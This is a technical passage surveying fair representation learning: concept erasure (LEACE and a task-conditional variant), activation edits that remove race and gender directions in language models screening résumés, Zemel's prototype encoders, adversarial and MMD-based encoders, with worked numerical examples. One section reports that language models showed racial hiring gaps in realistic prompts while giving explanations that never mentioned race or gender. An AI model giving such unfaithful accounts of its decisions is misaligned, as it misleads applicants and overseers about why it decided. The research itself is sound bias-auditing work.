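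A vendor who wanted to discriminate could do so more effectively by approving everyone between −1.36 and 1.36. This selects about 83% of the first group and 50% of the second. The 32-point gap equals the total variation distance between the two distributions, so no other rule based on this feature could produce a larger gap.

Feldman and colleagues' repair would solve this problem because it matches the spread as well as the mean, giving both groups a standard deviation of 1.5. De-Diego and colleagues also offer a version of their method that penalizes nonlinear dependence on S. For embeddings with hundreds of dimensions, *LEACE* conjectures that stopping every nonlinear predictor without destroying useful content is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

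### When the group and the outcome are associated

Even for linear predictors, equal group means can be the wrong target. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two versions of linear guardedness. The global version requires equal group means over the whole population, while the within-label version requires them separately among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0. The paper proves that if base rates differ between groups, no representation can satisfy both versions and still let a linear score distinguish the two outcomes on average.

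To see why, suppose that a linear score satisfies the within-label version. Its average is then g₁ among the qualified and g₀ among the unqualified, whichever group they belong to. If π_s is the base rate of group s, the group's average score is

π_s g₁ + (1 − π_s) g₀ = g₀ + π_s (g₁ − g₀).

The average scores of groups A and B therefore differ by (π_A − π_B)(g₁ − g₀). The global version requires this difference to be zero, so either the base rates are equal or g₁ = g₀, which means qualified and unqualified people have the same average score. In the table of loan applicants, a perfect score of 1 for the qualified and 0 for the unqualified would average 0.625 in A and 0.375 in B, and global erasure has to remove that difference.

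One way to cancel the correlation is to lower everyone's score in A relative to B. This makes it harder to tell qualified members of A from unqualified members of B. If the score separates qualified from unqualified people by a distance d within each group, the separation between these two sets shrinks to (1 − β)d, where β is the difference in base rates. Here it would fall by a quarter. It becomes easier to tell qualified members of B from unqualified members of A, but there are fewer such pairs.

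Task-conditional LEACE, a variant proposed by He and colleagues, is designed for the within-label version instead. It finds the direction between the group means among people with Y = 1 and the corresponding direction among people with Y = 0, then removes both. Fitting it requires Y and S, but applying it to new people requires neither.

They tested both methods on 19,237 chest radiographs from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. A hospital might share embeddings of such images so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, without revealing who has a chest tube, which is evidence of earlier treatment. Here Y is pneumothorax and S is the presence of a chest tube. The two are strongly associated, since 88% of the images with a tube show a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without. The results below are for embeddings from RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs. They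 are given as AUCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What a model predicts | Original embeddings | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, nonlinear model | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Same, linear model only | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |

LEACE lowered the linear model's AUC for pneumothorax by 0.176, while the task-conditional variant lowered it by only 0.042. But the two methods hid the tube about equally well among patients with the same diagnosis, though neither hid it completely.

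After LEACE, an attacker with both the embeddings and the diagnosis could still predict which patients with the same diagnosis had a tube, with an AUC of 0.771. A common check would have missed this leakage. The best attack on the embeddings alone reached an AUC of 0.804, lower than the 0.886 possible from the diagnosis alone, so an auditor might conclude that the embeddings reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis.

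Most of that remaining leakage is nonlinear, which LEACE is not guaranteed to prevent, so it is not evidence for the theorem. To isolate the linear leakage that the theorem does predict, He and colleagues ran a follow-up analysis in which they fitted the erasers on the same embeddings that they released, so that the guarantees held exactly. A linear attacker who knew the diagnosis still reached 0.564 and 0.530 in the two diagnosis groups after LEACE, compared with 0.502 and 0.483 after the task-conditional variant. The leakage that is unavoidable under the theorem was therefore small in this case, and the lost accuracy was the larger practical problem.

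He and colleagues also tried regressing the embeddings on S and subtracting the fitted part, as the Correlation Remover does. The adjusted embeddings leaked more than the originals. Across three image models, a nonlinear attacker's AUC among patients with the same diagnosis rose by 0.066 to 0.142. This can happen because shifting each group by its own amount can make its members identifiable, as with the adjusted loan scores.

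To check whether the results generalize, He and colleagues used CelebA, a set of 202,599 face photographs labeled for 40 attributes. They formed 85 pairs of attributes, each with one to predict and one to hide, such as smiling as the outcome and high cheekbones as the hidden attribute. They tested each pair with four image models. After LEACE, attackers given the outcome predicted the hidden attribute with average AUCs between 0.860 and 0.900. These attackers kept at least 91.5% of the advantage over guessing that they had with the original embeddings. Here too the leakage was mostly nonlinear, since a linear attacker reached an AUC of only 0.579 on one of the models.

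The task-conditional variant helped mainly where the two attributes were strongly associated. In the third of pairs with the strongest association, it removed about two thirds of the linear model's loss on comparisons between groups. In the weakest third, it slightly increased that loss. Averaged over all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The only medical evidence comes from a single pair, in which only 170 images show a tube without a pneumothorax.

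The variant also deliberately leaves some group information in place. The groups' overall means still differ by as much as the outcome explains, so a classifier trained on the result can violate demographic parity. He and colleagues describe within-label guardedness and global guardedness as linear counterparts of equalized odds and demographic parity, respectively, so a bank that chooses between the two erasers is also choosing between these measures of fairness.

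### Removing race and gender directions inside a language model

This kind of erasure also works inside a model while it is making a decision. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, asked language models whether to interview job applicants. They used real IT résumés and changed only the names, so the same résumé appeared to come from a Black or White, male or female candidate. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates.

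All the prompts contained instructions not to discriminate. With simple prompts, these instructions kept the racial gap below 2 percentage points in four openly available models. Karvonen and Marks then added realistic details, such as a company's name, location and culture. With details about Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black candidates. Three commercial models developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. When Karvonen and Marks asked for explanations in settings with significant bias, none of the explanations mentioned race or gender.

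Their remedy edits the model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer as it processes a text. They ran the model on separate, synthetic texts about people from each group and took the difference between the groups' average activations. After dividing each component by its standard deviation and scaling the result to length 1, they had a direction u for race and another for gender. For each direction, they replaced every activation v with

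v′ = v − (u·v − b) u,

where u·v is the activation's position along the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups' average positions. The edit moves every activation to that midpoint, at every layer and every word or word fragment. In early trials, they had moved activations to zero instead, and the Gemma-3 models stopped giving valid answers. *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025), by Nguyen and Tan, reports something similar. Setting an internal representation of race to its average reduced bias best, while projecting it out broke the hiring task.

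In the four open models, the edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and to less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked when the résumés did not state race but mentioned an alumni group from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly White one, such as Georgetown. The directions therefore captured this proxy for race, even though they came from texts that signalled race in other ways. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 points (Mistral Small 24B) and 3.7 points (Gemma-3 12B).

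These results show that the edit makes decisions less sensitive to signals of race and gender. This is a narrower goal than hiding the group, and Karvonen and Marks did not aim to remove all demographic information from the activations. Their test avoids the conflict that He and colleagues describe because each résumé appears once for each group, so qualifications are not associated with group. Among real applicants, qualifications and group may be associated, and removing a direction could then reduce accuracy more.

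The bias that such an edit must correct also varies between models. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of fourteen language models, found that an OpenAI model from 2023 favoured White candidates by 2.1 points, one from 2024 favoured Black candidates by 0.6 points, and one from 2026 showed no significant gap. An edit that moves both groups to a midpoint does not depend on which group the model favours, but it covers only the attributes someone has chosen. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (2026) reports that language models also penalize disabled candidates, a group that Karvonen and Marks did not test.

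## Learning prototypes that stand in for people

An encoder can also replace a person's data with a description of how closely the person resembles a few invented profiles, called prototypes. Zemel and colleagues built the first learned fair representation this way in 2013. In lending data, one prototype might have a high income and a long credit history, and another a low income and several missed payments. The encoder gives each applicant a list of probabilities, one for each prototype, and the bank classifies applicants from that list. Training is meant to make each prototype equally common in both groups, so that an applicant's prototype doesn't help predict the applicant's group.

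### How the encoder assigns people and what it minimizes

Each prototype k is a point v_k with the same features as a person. The encoder measures the distance d from a person's features x to each of the K prototypes and turns the distances into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

P(Z=k | x) = exp(−d(x, v_k)) / Σ_j exp(−d(x, v_j)).

Nearer prototypes get higher probabilities, and the probabilities add up to 1. With two prototypes, only the difference between the distances matters. A person who is 2 units nearer to the first prototype than to the second goes to the first with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The distance itself is a weighted sum over features,

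d(x, v_k) = Σ_i α_i (x_i − v_{k,i})²,

so a feature i with a weight α_i of zero has no influence on the assignment. Training sets these weights, which is how the method learns part of the distance measure that Dwork and colleagues had needed someone to supply.

Training also sets the positions of the prototypes and a number w_k between 0 and 1 for each one, which is the predicted chance that a person assigned to it is qualified. It searches for the values that minimize

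L = A_z L_z + A_x L_x + A_y L_y,

where A_z, A_x and A_y are weights that the designer chooses. Let M_{n,k} be the probability that person n goes to prototype k. The three losses are:

- Parity: L_z = Σ_k |average of M_{n,k} in group A − average of M_{n,k} in group B|. It is zero when every prototype has the same average probability in both groups.
- Reconstruction: L_x = Σ_n (x_n − x̂_n)², where x̂_n = Σ_k M_{n,k} v_k. This blends the prototypes in proportion to the person's probabilities and compares the blend with the person's real features.
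- Prediction: L_y = −Σ_n [y_n log ŷ_n + (1 − y_n) log(1 − ŷ_n)], where ŷ_n = Σ_k M_{n,k} w_k is the person's score. It is low when qualified people have high scores and unqualified people have low ones.

Zemel and colleagues fixed A_x at 0.01 and tried values from 0.1 to 10 for the other two weights, and also zero for A_z. They tried 10, 20 and 30 prototypes and found that larger numbers improved accuracy but worsened fairness, according to the University of Waterloo lecture slides *Learning Fair Representation*. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit, still distributes the method, with defaults of five prototypes and weights of 50 for parity, 0.01 for reconstruction and 1 for prediction. In the formulas above, the reconstruction and prediction losses grow with the number of people, but the parity loss does not. Unless a program replaces the sums with averages, weights that work on one dataset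 will therefore give too little or too much parity on a dataset of a different size.

### One pass with four applicants

Suppose a bank has records of four past applicants, each with two yes/no features. The first feature is whether the applicant lives in the north of the city. Everyone in group A lives in the north and everyone in group B lives in the south, so this feature is a perfect proxy for group membership.

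| Applicant | Group | Lives in the north | Pays bills on time | Repaid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose prototype 1 is at (1, 1) with w₁ = 0.9, prototype 2 is at (0, 0) with w₂ = 0.1, and both features start with a weight of 1. Applicant 1 is at distance 0 from prototype 1 and distance 2 from prototype 2, so the probability of prototype 1 is 0.88. Applicants 2 and 3 each match one feature of each prototype, so their probability is 0.50. Applicant 4's is 0.12.

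The average probability of prototype 1 is therefore 0.69 in group A and 0.31 in group B. The difference is 0.38 for each prototype, so the parity loss is 0.76. Applicant 2 has features (1, 0) but a blend of (0.5, 0.5), which adds 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 to the reconstruction loss. The four scores are 0.80, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.20, so the model does not yet distinguish applicant 2, who defaulted, from applicant 3, who repaid.

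The next calculation reduces the weight on location to 0 and raises the weight on payment to 2, with everything else unchanged. The totals below use A_z = 5, A_x = 0.01 and A_y = 1.

| | Weights (1, 1) | Weights (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of prototype 1, applicants 1 to 4 | 0.88, 0.50, 0.50, 0.12 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.88, 0.12 |
| Parity loss | 0.76 | 0 |
| Reconstruction loss | 1.06 | 1.64 |
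| Prediction loss | 1.82 | 0.87 |
| Total | 5.64 | 0.89 |

The reconstruction loss rises because the assignments no longer contain any information about where people live, but the total loss still falls because reconstruction has such a small weight. Real training adjusts the prototypes, feature weights and predictions together, in many small steps. The trade-off is also rarely as easy as in this example, where location doesn't help predict repayment once the payment record is known. If it did, dropping it would raise the prediction loss, and the outcome would depend on A_z and A_y.

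### Why the encoder needs the group of every new applicant

Zemel and colleagues gave each group its own set of feature weights because the same quality can mean different things in different groups. Dwork and colleagues had given the example of talented students who choose different fields depending on their group. In Zemel and colleagues' version, high grades in economics predict success at university in one community, while excellence in sports predicts it in another.

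Suppose one prototype is a student strong in both economics and sports, (1, 1), and the other is a student weak in both, (0, 0). In community A, economics has a weight of 3 and sports a weight of 1. In community B, the weights are reversed. Consider two students, one from each community, who are both strong in economics and weak in sports. The student from A is at distance 1 from the strong prototype and 3 from the weak one, so is assigned to the strong prototype with probability 0.88. For the student from B, the distances are reversed and the probability is 0.12.

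The encoder therefore can't process an applicant without knowing S, and it treats people with identical features differently because of their group. That raises the same legal difficulty as Feldman and colleagues' repair, even if the vendor never sees S. The method's claim to treat similar people similarly is also limited, because the shared formula brings neighbours together only within a group. In the census data, the weights for men and women differed most on whether a person had never married, which had the larger weight for women.

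### The experiments of 2013

Zemel and colleagues used three datasets. The German credit data covers 1,000 bank customers. The outcome is whether a customer has good or bad credit, and the protected attribute is age. The Adult data covers 45,222 people from the US census. The outcome is whether a person's income is above $50,000, and the protected attribute is sex. The Heritage Health data covers 147,473 patients described by 1,157 features. The outcome is whether a patient will spend any days in hospital in a given year, and the protected attribute is being over 65.

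They compared their method with ordinary logistic regression and two earlier fairness methods. One uses naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and changes some training labels so that both groups have the same share of positive outcomes. The other is logistic regression with a penalty that grows as the predictions contain more information about S. They chose each method's settings on separate validation data, first by minimizing "discrimination", their name for the gap in predictions between groups, and then by maximizing accuracy minus discrimination.

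By both criteria, the prototypes kept discrimination very low and accuracy fairly high. The relabelling method did well on the census data but much worse on the larger hospital data. Zemel and colleagues found their own result surprising because their parity loss applies to the assignments, whereas the regression penalty applies directly to the decisions.

They also measured consistency, which compares each person's prediction with the predictions for that person's nearest neighbours. The prototypes scored highest on all three datasets. But a classifier that gives everyone the same answer has perfect consistency and no discrimination, so these two measures mean little unless the classifier being tested is much more accurate than that one. The results on the hospital data are doubtful for this reason. When Louizos, Swersky and colleagues (2015) repeated the comparison with their own implementation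 in *The Variational Fair Autoencoder*, only 15% of patients had been in hospital, and every classifier seemed to predict "no" for everyone.

Zemel and colleagues also tested the representation itself in three ways. On the census data, the largest difference between men and women in the average probability of any prototype was 0.0027. On all three datasets, accuracy in predicting S was much closer to the 50% expected from random guessing when the predictor used the prototype probabilities instead of the original features. The third test was whether the representation could be reused for a second prediction task. They removed age from the census features, trained the encoder with income as the outcome, and then used the same assignments to predict age. Accuracy was less than 7% lower than when predicting age from the original features, while discrimination was more than 97% lower.

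### Equal averages do not hide the group

The parity loss compares averages, and whether equal averages hide the group depends on what the vendor receives. The data owner could draw one prototype at random for each person, using that person's probabilities, and release only its number. If the average probabilities are equal, each number is equally common in both groups, so the released number is independent of S and the proof that independence gives demographic parity applies. With the figure of 0.0027 and at most 30 prototypes, the total variation distance between the two groups' distributions of released numbers is at most half of 30 × 0.0027. A vendor who saw only the number therefore couldn't produce a gap in selection rates above about 4 percentage points.

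But Zemel and colleagues' classifier does not use a drawn prototype. It uses the whole list of probabilities, and so did their test of predicting age. Two groups can have the same average list even if no individual list occurs in both. Suppose the groups have these assignments:

| People | Probability of prototype 1 | Probability of prototype 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Half of B | 0.99 | 0.01 |
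| The other half of B | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Both groups average 0.50 for each prototype, so the parity loss is zero. Yet anyone who sees a person's list can tell their group with certainty. Suppose prototype 1 predicts acceptance, with w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, so each person's score is their probability of prototype 1. With a cut-off of 0.6, the vendor accepts nobody from A and half of B. With a cut-off of 0.4, the vendor accepts everyone from A and still half of B. A vendor who wanted to discriminate as much as possible could accept only people with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, which means all of A and none of B.

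Louizos and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2013 paper, describe the same weakness. It is easy to produce when each group has its own feature weights. If all the weights for one group are close to zero, every prototype is at nearly the same distance from each person in that group, so everyone in it gets a nearly even list. Large weights for the other group produce lists with values close to 0 or 1. The other two losses discourage this, because nearly even lists give poor reconstructions and predictions. However, both losses add up errors over people, so a small group has little effect on them.

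The 2013 paper does contain a proof about fairness to the two groups, but it covers only average scores. A group's average score is

average of ŷ_n = Σ_k w_k · (average of M_{n,k}).

The score is a weighted sum of the probabilities, so if the averages on the right are equal in both groups, the average scores are too. As with LEACE, the guarantee does not extend to decisions made with a cut-off.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Retiring ΔDP*, criticize using average scores to measure demographic parity and name the 2013 paper as an example. In one example, four people in the first group score 0.4 and a fifth scores 0.9, while all six people in the second group score 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but a cut-off of 0.45 would select one in five from the first group and everyone from the second. They also prove that the gap in average scores is never larger than the gap in selection rates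 averaged over all cut-offs from 0 to 1. The measure can therefore make a model look fairer, but not less fair, than it is on average across those cut-offs.

This happens in trained models too. Han and colleagues trained a neural network on US employment data with a penalty on the gap in average scores between men and women. The averages became almost equal, but the distributions of scores still differed.

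Zemel and colleagues did not make entirely clear which measure they reported. They describe discrimination as a difference in the proportion of positive classifications, but their formula averages ŷ, which they define as a probability. Han and colleagues read the measure as a gap in average scores, while Louizos and colleagues counted decisions when they used it.

If the formulas mean what they say, equal average assignments nearly guarantee good results in all three tests of the representation. The figure of 0.0027 is itself a difference between averages. The discrimination of any weighted sum of the assignments must be small when the averages match, whether the sum predicts income or age, which accounts for most of the 97% fall. The test of predicting S has the same problem. It used a weighted sum ŝ of the probabilities and measured accuracy as 1 minus the average of |s − ŝ|. If ŝ stays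 between 0 and 1 and averages a in both groups, and a share p of people have S = 1, the accuracy is

1 − p(1 − a) − (1 − p)a,

which can never exceed the larger of p and 1 − p. In the table above, with groups of equal size, it would be exactly 50% although each list reveals the group. Zemel and colleagues acknowledged that the result was specific to their way of predicting S.

Louizos and colleagues got a different result when they used a random forest, which combines many decision trees and can detect nonlinear patterns, to predict sex from the 2013 method's representation of the census data. They found that the representation still contained information about sex. They found no such leakage in the German data. Yet on the census data, the 2013 method had the highest accuracy and the lowest discrimination of the methods they compared. Both findings can hold because even if one vendor's classifier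 discriminates little, another vendor can still use the remaining information. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, later searched for leftover group information on a far larger scale, with 225,000 model fits.

Releasing a drawn prototype instead of the list would close this loophole, but in the example of the four applicants, 12% of people who pay on time would receive prototype 2 by bad luck, and the bank would probably reject them. *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024) points out that randomized decisions can also differ when the same person applies twice. The owner would have to draw once for each person and keep the result, or a vendor could request many draws for the same person and recover the probabilities from how often each prototype came up.

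### Parity with the wrong people

Zemel and colleagues themselves warned that parity can hold even when outcomes are "blatantly unfair to individuals". Like Dwork and colleagues, they gave the example of an employer who deliberately interviews unqualified minority candidates.

The parity loss cannot prevent this because it does not contain the outcome Y. Take many applicants like the four above and let the bank approve everyone who draws prototype 1. In group A, the probability of prototype 1 is 0.88 for people who will repay and 0.12 for people who will not. The average is 0.50, and 88% of the approved applicants repay. Three possible assignments for group B all have the same average:

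| Probability of prototype 1 in B, will repay | Will not repay | Approved in B | Of those, repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.88 | 0.12 | 50% | 88% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.12 | 0.88 | 50% | 12% |

The parity loss is zero in every row, and here the vendor sees only the drawn prototype, so the problem does not depend on leakage. The last row is the malicious employer's strategy. The middle row, which Dwork and colleagues also warned about, can arise without malice. A vendor who selects members of a group at random, instead of looking for the qualified ones, gives the group a bad record that may later seem to justify rejecting it.

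The prediction loss is lowest when assignments separate people who repay from people who do not, so minimising it favours the first row. The reconstruction loss also helps, by keeping information about each person. But a designer can weaken both penalties by changing A_y and A_x, whereas Dwork and colleagues strictly required similar treatment. The three measures in the 2013 comparison (accuracy, discrimination and consistency) do not show whether qualified members of both groups fared equally well.

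Zemel and colleagues listed a related problem as open. The methods of the time tried to remove every difference between groups, even when group membership was truly associated with the outcome, such as success at university. Zemel and colleagues could have their own method aim for a fixed but unequal proportion instead, but they considered this a quota and hoped for more flexible control.

### What a few prototypes can represent

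Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *iFair*, call the 2013 model "powerful and elegant" but object that it has to balance three goals and requires the designer to name a single protected group in advance. Their method keeps the prototypes but drops the parity and prediction losses. It tries to preserve people's features and the distances between people, as measured without the protected attributes. It can therefore be used for ranking as well as yes/no decisions, but it no longer aims for equal selection rates. They suggest adjusting the final decisions to correct those rates where the law requires it.

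Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, found that the 2013 method was also hard to train, because it was sensitive to its settings and starting values and often got stuck. It gave good results only after many attempts, so they tried 100 settings for each method on each of five random splits of the data. Their alternative, which used neural networks, balanced accuracy and discrimination better on the census data at every trade-off they considered, and significantly better at most of them.

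The prototypes also limit how much information the representation can contain. Every reconstruction is a blend of the same K profiles, which may be adequate for 14 census attributes. Edwards and Storkey point out that, for photographs, the method would have to rebuild each picture by mixing a few templates. Zemel and colleagues had already proposed replacing prototypes with richer representations, in which many numbers vary separately for each person.

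## Training neural encoders to hide the group

A neural network can serve as a more flexible encoder than a set of prototypes. It passes a person's features through layers of simple calculations and outputs a list of numbers Z, which do not have to describe a position among a few profiles. Training adjusts the network to minimize a sum of the form

task loss + weight × group loss.

The task loss is low if Z contains what a vendor needs to predict the outcome Y or reconstruct the features X. The group loss is low if Z contains little information about S. If the group loss has a weight of zero, training produces an ordinary encoder. If the weight is very large, training favours an encoder that gives everyone the same Z, which hides the group completely but gives a lender no information about individual applicants. The methods below differ in how they measure or limit the group information and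 in whether the encoder needs S for new applicants.

### Training against an adversary

One way to measure group information is to train a second network, called the adversary, to predict S from Z. Edwards and Storkey brought this idea to fair classification in 2015, and Madras and colleagues built on their design. Their system has four networks. The encoder turns X, and optionally S, into Z. A classifier predicts Y from Z, a decoder reconstructs X from Z and S, and the adversary guesses S from Z. The encoder, classifier and decoder minimize, and the adversary maximizes, the quantity

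L = α L_class + β L_rec + γ L_adv.

The first two terms are the errors of the classifier and the decoder. The third is the adversary's score, which rises as its guesses improve. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the adversary fixed and adjust the other three networks slightly to lower L.
2. Keep those three fixed and adjust the adversary slightly to raise L.

The second step makes the adversary better at detecting group information in the current Z, and the first step removes some of that information. After training, the data owner keeps only the encoder.

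Let s be 1 for members of group A and 0 for members of group B, and let h(z) be the adversary's guess. For demographic parity, the score is

L_adv = 1 − (average of |h(z) − s| in A) − (average of |h(z) − s| in B).

An adversary's score is 0 if it gives the same guess for everyone and 1 if it is always right. In the first section's table of 32 loan applicants, let Z be the credit score. An adversary that guesses A for 0.75 and B for 0.25 is wrong about 4 of the 16 people in each group, so it scores 1 − 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.5. This equals the bank's gap in selection rates, because any classifier's decisions can serve as guesses about the group. The best possible adversary's score is the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, which limits the gap for every classifier on Z (see the first section). A trained network may score lower than this best adversary, so its score does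 not guarantee a limit on the gap.

To see what the weight γ does, suppose the bank has only these scores, sets α = 1 and β = 0, and uses the share of wrong decisions as L_class. The table compares three encoders.

| Encoder | Wrong decisions | Adversary's score | L with γ = 0.2 | L with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on the credit score | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Also raises eight random low scorers in B to the high score | 0.375 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
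| Gives everyone the same code | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With γ = 0.2, passing on the score gives the lowest total. With γ = 1, the second encoder gives the lowest total, but it leads to about four more wrong decisions out of 32 and requires data on who belongs to B. An encoder given only the credit score could do no better at γ = 1 than assigning everyone the same code. The practical reason for giving an encoder S is that it can then hide the group while keeping more of the useful information. The bank then needs S for every new applicant.

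To aim at equalized odds instead, Madras and colleagues also give the adversary the outcome Y and score its guesses separately among the qualified and the unqualified:

L_adv = 2 − (the sum, over the four combinations of group and outcome, of the average of |h(z, y) − s|).

The best adversary's score is now at least the sum of any classifier's gaps in true and false positive rates. The code in the first section gave a 1 to eight people from each group but predicted repayment better in A than in B. An adversary given only that code scores 0. If it is also given Y, it can guess A for qualified people with a code of 1 and B for unqualified people with a code of 1, and it scores 0.13 + 0.40 = 0.53. So training for demographic parity would not change that encoder, but training for equalized odds would.

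Averaging the errors within each group matters when one group is small. Earlier adversaries used cross-entropy, a standard loss for predicting categories, averaged over everybody. In an example from Madras and colleagues, worked out here for 1,000 people, 950 belong to a majority and 50 to a minority. Z is 1 for 30 of the majority and 20 of the minority, and 0 for everyone else. The majority is larger even among people with Z = 1, so an adversary that picks the likelier group always picks the majority, and Z appears to contain no information about group membership. Yet 40% of the minority and 3% of the majority have Z = 1, a gap of 37 points that a vendor could exploit. The example slightly understates how well cross-entropy works, because the adversary's predicted probabilities do differ between the two values of Z, and the encoder trains against those probabilities.

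On the 1994 census data, Madras and colleagues trained an encoder on X and S, froze it, and then trained an ordinary classifier, with no fairness constraint, on its output. When the gap between men and women on a given fairness measure was small, the adversary designed for that measure tended to give the best accuracy. The results were less consistent at larger gaps, which they attributed to unstable adversarial training.

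Their other experiment better fits the situation of an owner who doesn't know how vendors will use Z. It used the Heritage Health data, with an age threshold of 70 as the protected attribute. They trained the encoder to reconstruct the patients' records, because an adversary working against a single classifier would remove everything that classifier did not need. Then they used Z to predict ten kinds of insurance claim. The equalized odds gap was on average about 20% smaller than for a network trained directly on the original data. On seven of the ten tasks, the gap was the smallest among the five methods, and accuracy fell only slightly more than with the other methods that reused a representation.

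Two of those other methods had applied a fairness constraint to the classifier's decisions on the original task instead of to Z. On the new tasks, their representations produced gaps about as large as those from an unconstrained network. This is good evidence for constraining Z when later uses are unknown, although it comes from one dataset. Large gaps also remained, and for one condition the gaps in the two error rates added up to 0.44.

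Gradient reversal replaces the two alternating steps with one. A gradient gives the direction in which to change each parameter to lower a loss. The adversary's parameters change in that direction as usual, but a layer between the adversary and the encoder multiplies the gradient by −1 before it reaches the encoder. If raising an encoder parameter would help the adversary, the update lowers it. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues, 2026) uses this method in the system described at the end of this section.

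Adversarial training may not converge, so some designers add a second penalty. Chen, Qian and Chen (2026), in *FairITR*, train networks that recommend treatments, such as aspirin or heparin after a stroke. An adversary predicts S from each network's last hidden layer, and a separate penalty reduces the covariance between the network's outputs and S. They also tested the method on a marketing campaign with 64,000 customers, where the protected attribute was whether a customer had recently bought women's merchandise. The method with the highest estimated website visit rate, 18.4%, had a total variation distance of 0.50 between its recommendations for the two groups. *FairITR* had a distance of 0.05 and an estimated visit rate of 18.3%. But the adversary was a linear classifier, which can miss nonlinear traces of the group, and the network still needs S whenever it recommends a treatment.

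### Pulling the groups' distributions together

Another option is to compute a distance between the two groups' codes and add it to the loss. The most common choice is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Louizos and colleagues used in 2015. It relies on a kernel k, a function that is 1 for two identical codes and approaches 0 as they move apart. The squared MMD is

(average k within A) + (average k within B) − 2 × (average k between A and B).

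Suppose that Z is a single number and that each group has two people. The codes are 0 and 2 in A, and both are 1 in B. With the kernel k(z, z′) = exp(−(z − z′)²), and counting each person's pairing with themselves,

- the average within A is (1 + 1 + e⁻⁴ + e⁻⁴)/4 ≈ 0.51,
- the average within B is 1,
- the average between A and B is e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37.

The squared MMD is therefore 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 ≈ 0.77. Both groups have an average code of 1, so a penalty that compared only averages, like the parity loss for prototypes, would be zero. The MMD penalty falls to 0.31 if the encoder moves B's codes to 0.5 and 1.5, and to zero if it moves them to 0 and 2. Training can reduce this penalty by following its gradient, without an adversary.

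The result depends on the width of the kernel. With exp(−(z − z′)²/100), the original codes would give a value of only 0.0003, though they reveal everyone's group. With unlimited data, a Gaussian kernel gives exactly zero only if the distributions are identical, but a value near zero is harder to interpret. In the Heritage Health experiment, one of the methods that constrained only decisions had an MMD almost as low as that of Madras and colleagues' own encoder. Yet a new network predicted the age group with 78.7% accuracy from that method's codes, compared with 76.1% from their encoder's codes. Always guessing the larger group would be about 74% accurate.

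MMD and adversarial training are more closely related than they look. Both are versions of an integral probability metric, which is

max over v in V of |average of v(Z) in A − average of v(Z) in B|,

where V is a set of functions that the designer chooses. If V contains every yes/no test, this is the total variation distance, which Madras and colleagues' adversary approximates. If V contains every function that changes by at most 1 for each unit of distance between codes, it is the Wasserstein distance. This is the average distance that one group's codes have to travel to match the other's, which is 1 in the example above. MMD uses a set of functions defined by the kernel, for which the maximum has a formula. For the other two sets, somebody has to search for the best function, and an adversary is one way to search.

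Feng, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework*, train a "critic" to estimate the Wasserstein distance and add its weighted estimate to the reconstruction error. The encoder takes only X, so the owner needs S only during training. They argue that reducing the distance directly makes optimization easier than training against a classifier, and that a small distance limits the gap in average scores for every vendor whose scoring rule is smooth enough.

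That argument depends on an accurate estimate of the distance, but their critic is linear, so it can compare only the groups' average codes. In the example with four people, its estimate would be 0 instead of 1. The limit is also of little use for decisions with a cut-off. If everyone in A has the code 0 and everyone in B has 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is only 0.01, but a cut-off between the two values separates the groups completely.

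*Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) argues that the MMD penalty does not extend readily to attributes that are continuous, such as age, or that have more than two values. Louizos and colleagues had already handled several categories by comparing each group with everyone, but this fails for exact ages because each value may occur only once in the data. A designer can sort ages into bins, but the result may then depend heavily on the bin boundaries.

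Kong, Kim and Kim (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes using Expectation of Integral Probability Metrics*, avoid bins by comparing each person's neighbours in age with everyone else:

1. For each person i, give every other person j a weight w_ij that falls with the difference between their ages. With a Gaussian weight and a bandwidth of five years, someone aged 41 counts 0.98 towards the comparison for a 40-year-old, and someone aged 60 counts 0.0003. Then rescale the weights to add up to 1.
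2. Compute the MMD between the weighted codes and the unweighted codes of the same people.
3. Average this over all n people, multiply by a weight λ, and add the result to the prediction loss.

With a kernel κ on the codes, the penalty before multiplying by λ is

(1/n) Σ_i [Σ_{j,k≠i} a_ij a_ik κ(Z_j, Z_k)]^(1/2), where a_ij = w_ij − 1/(n − 1).

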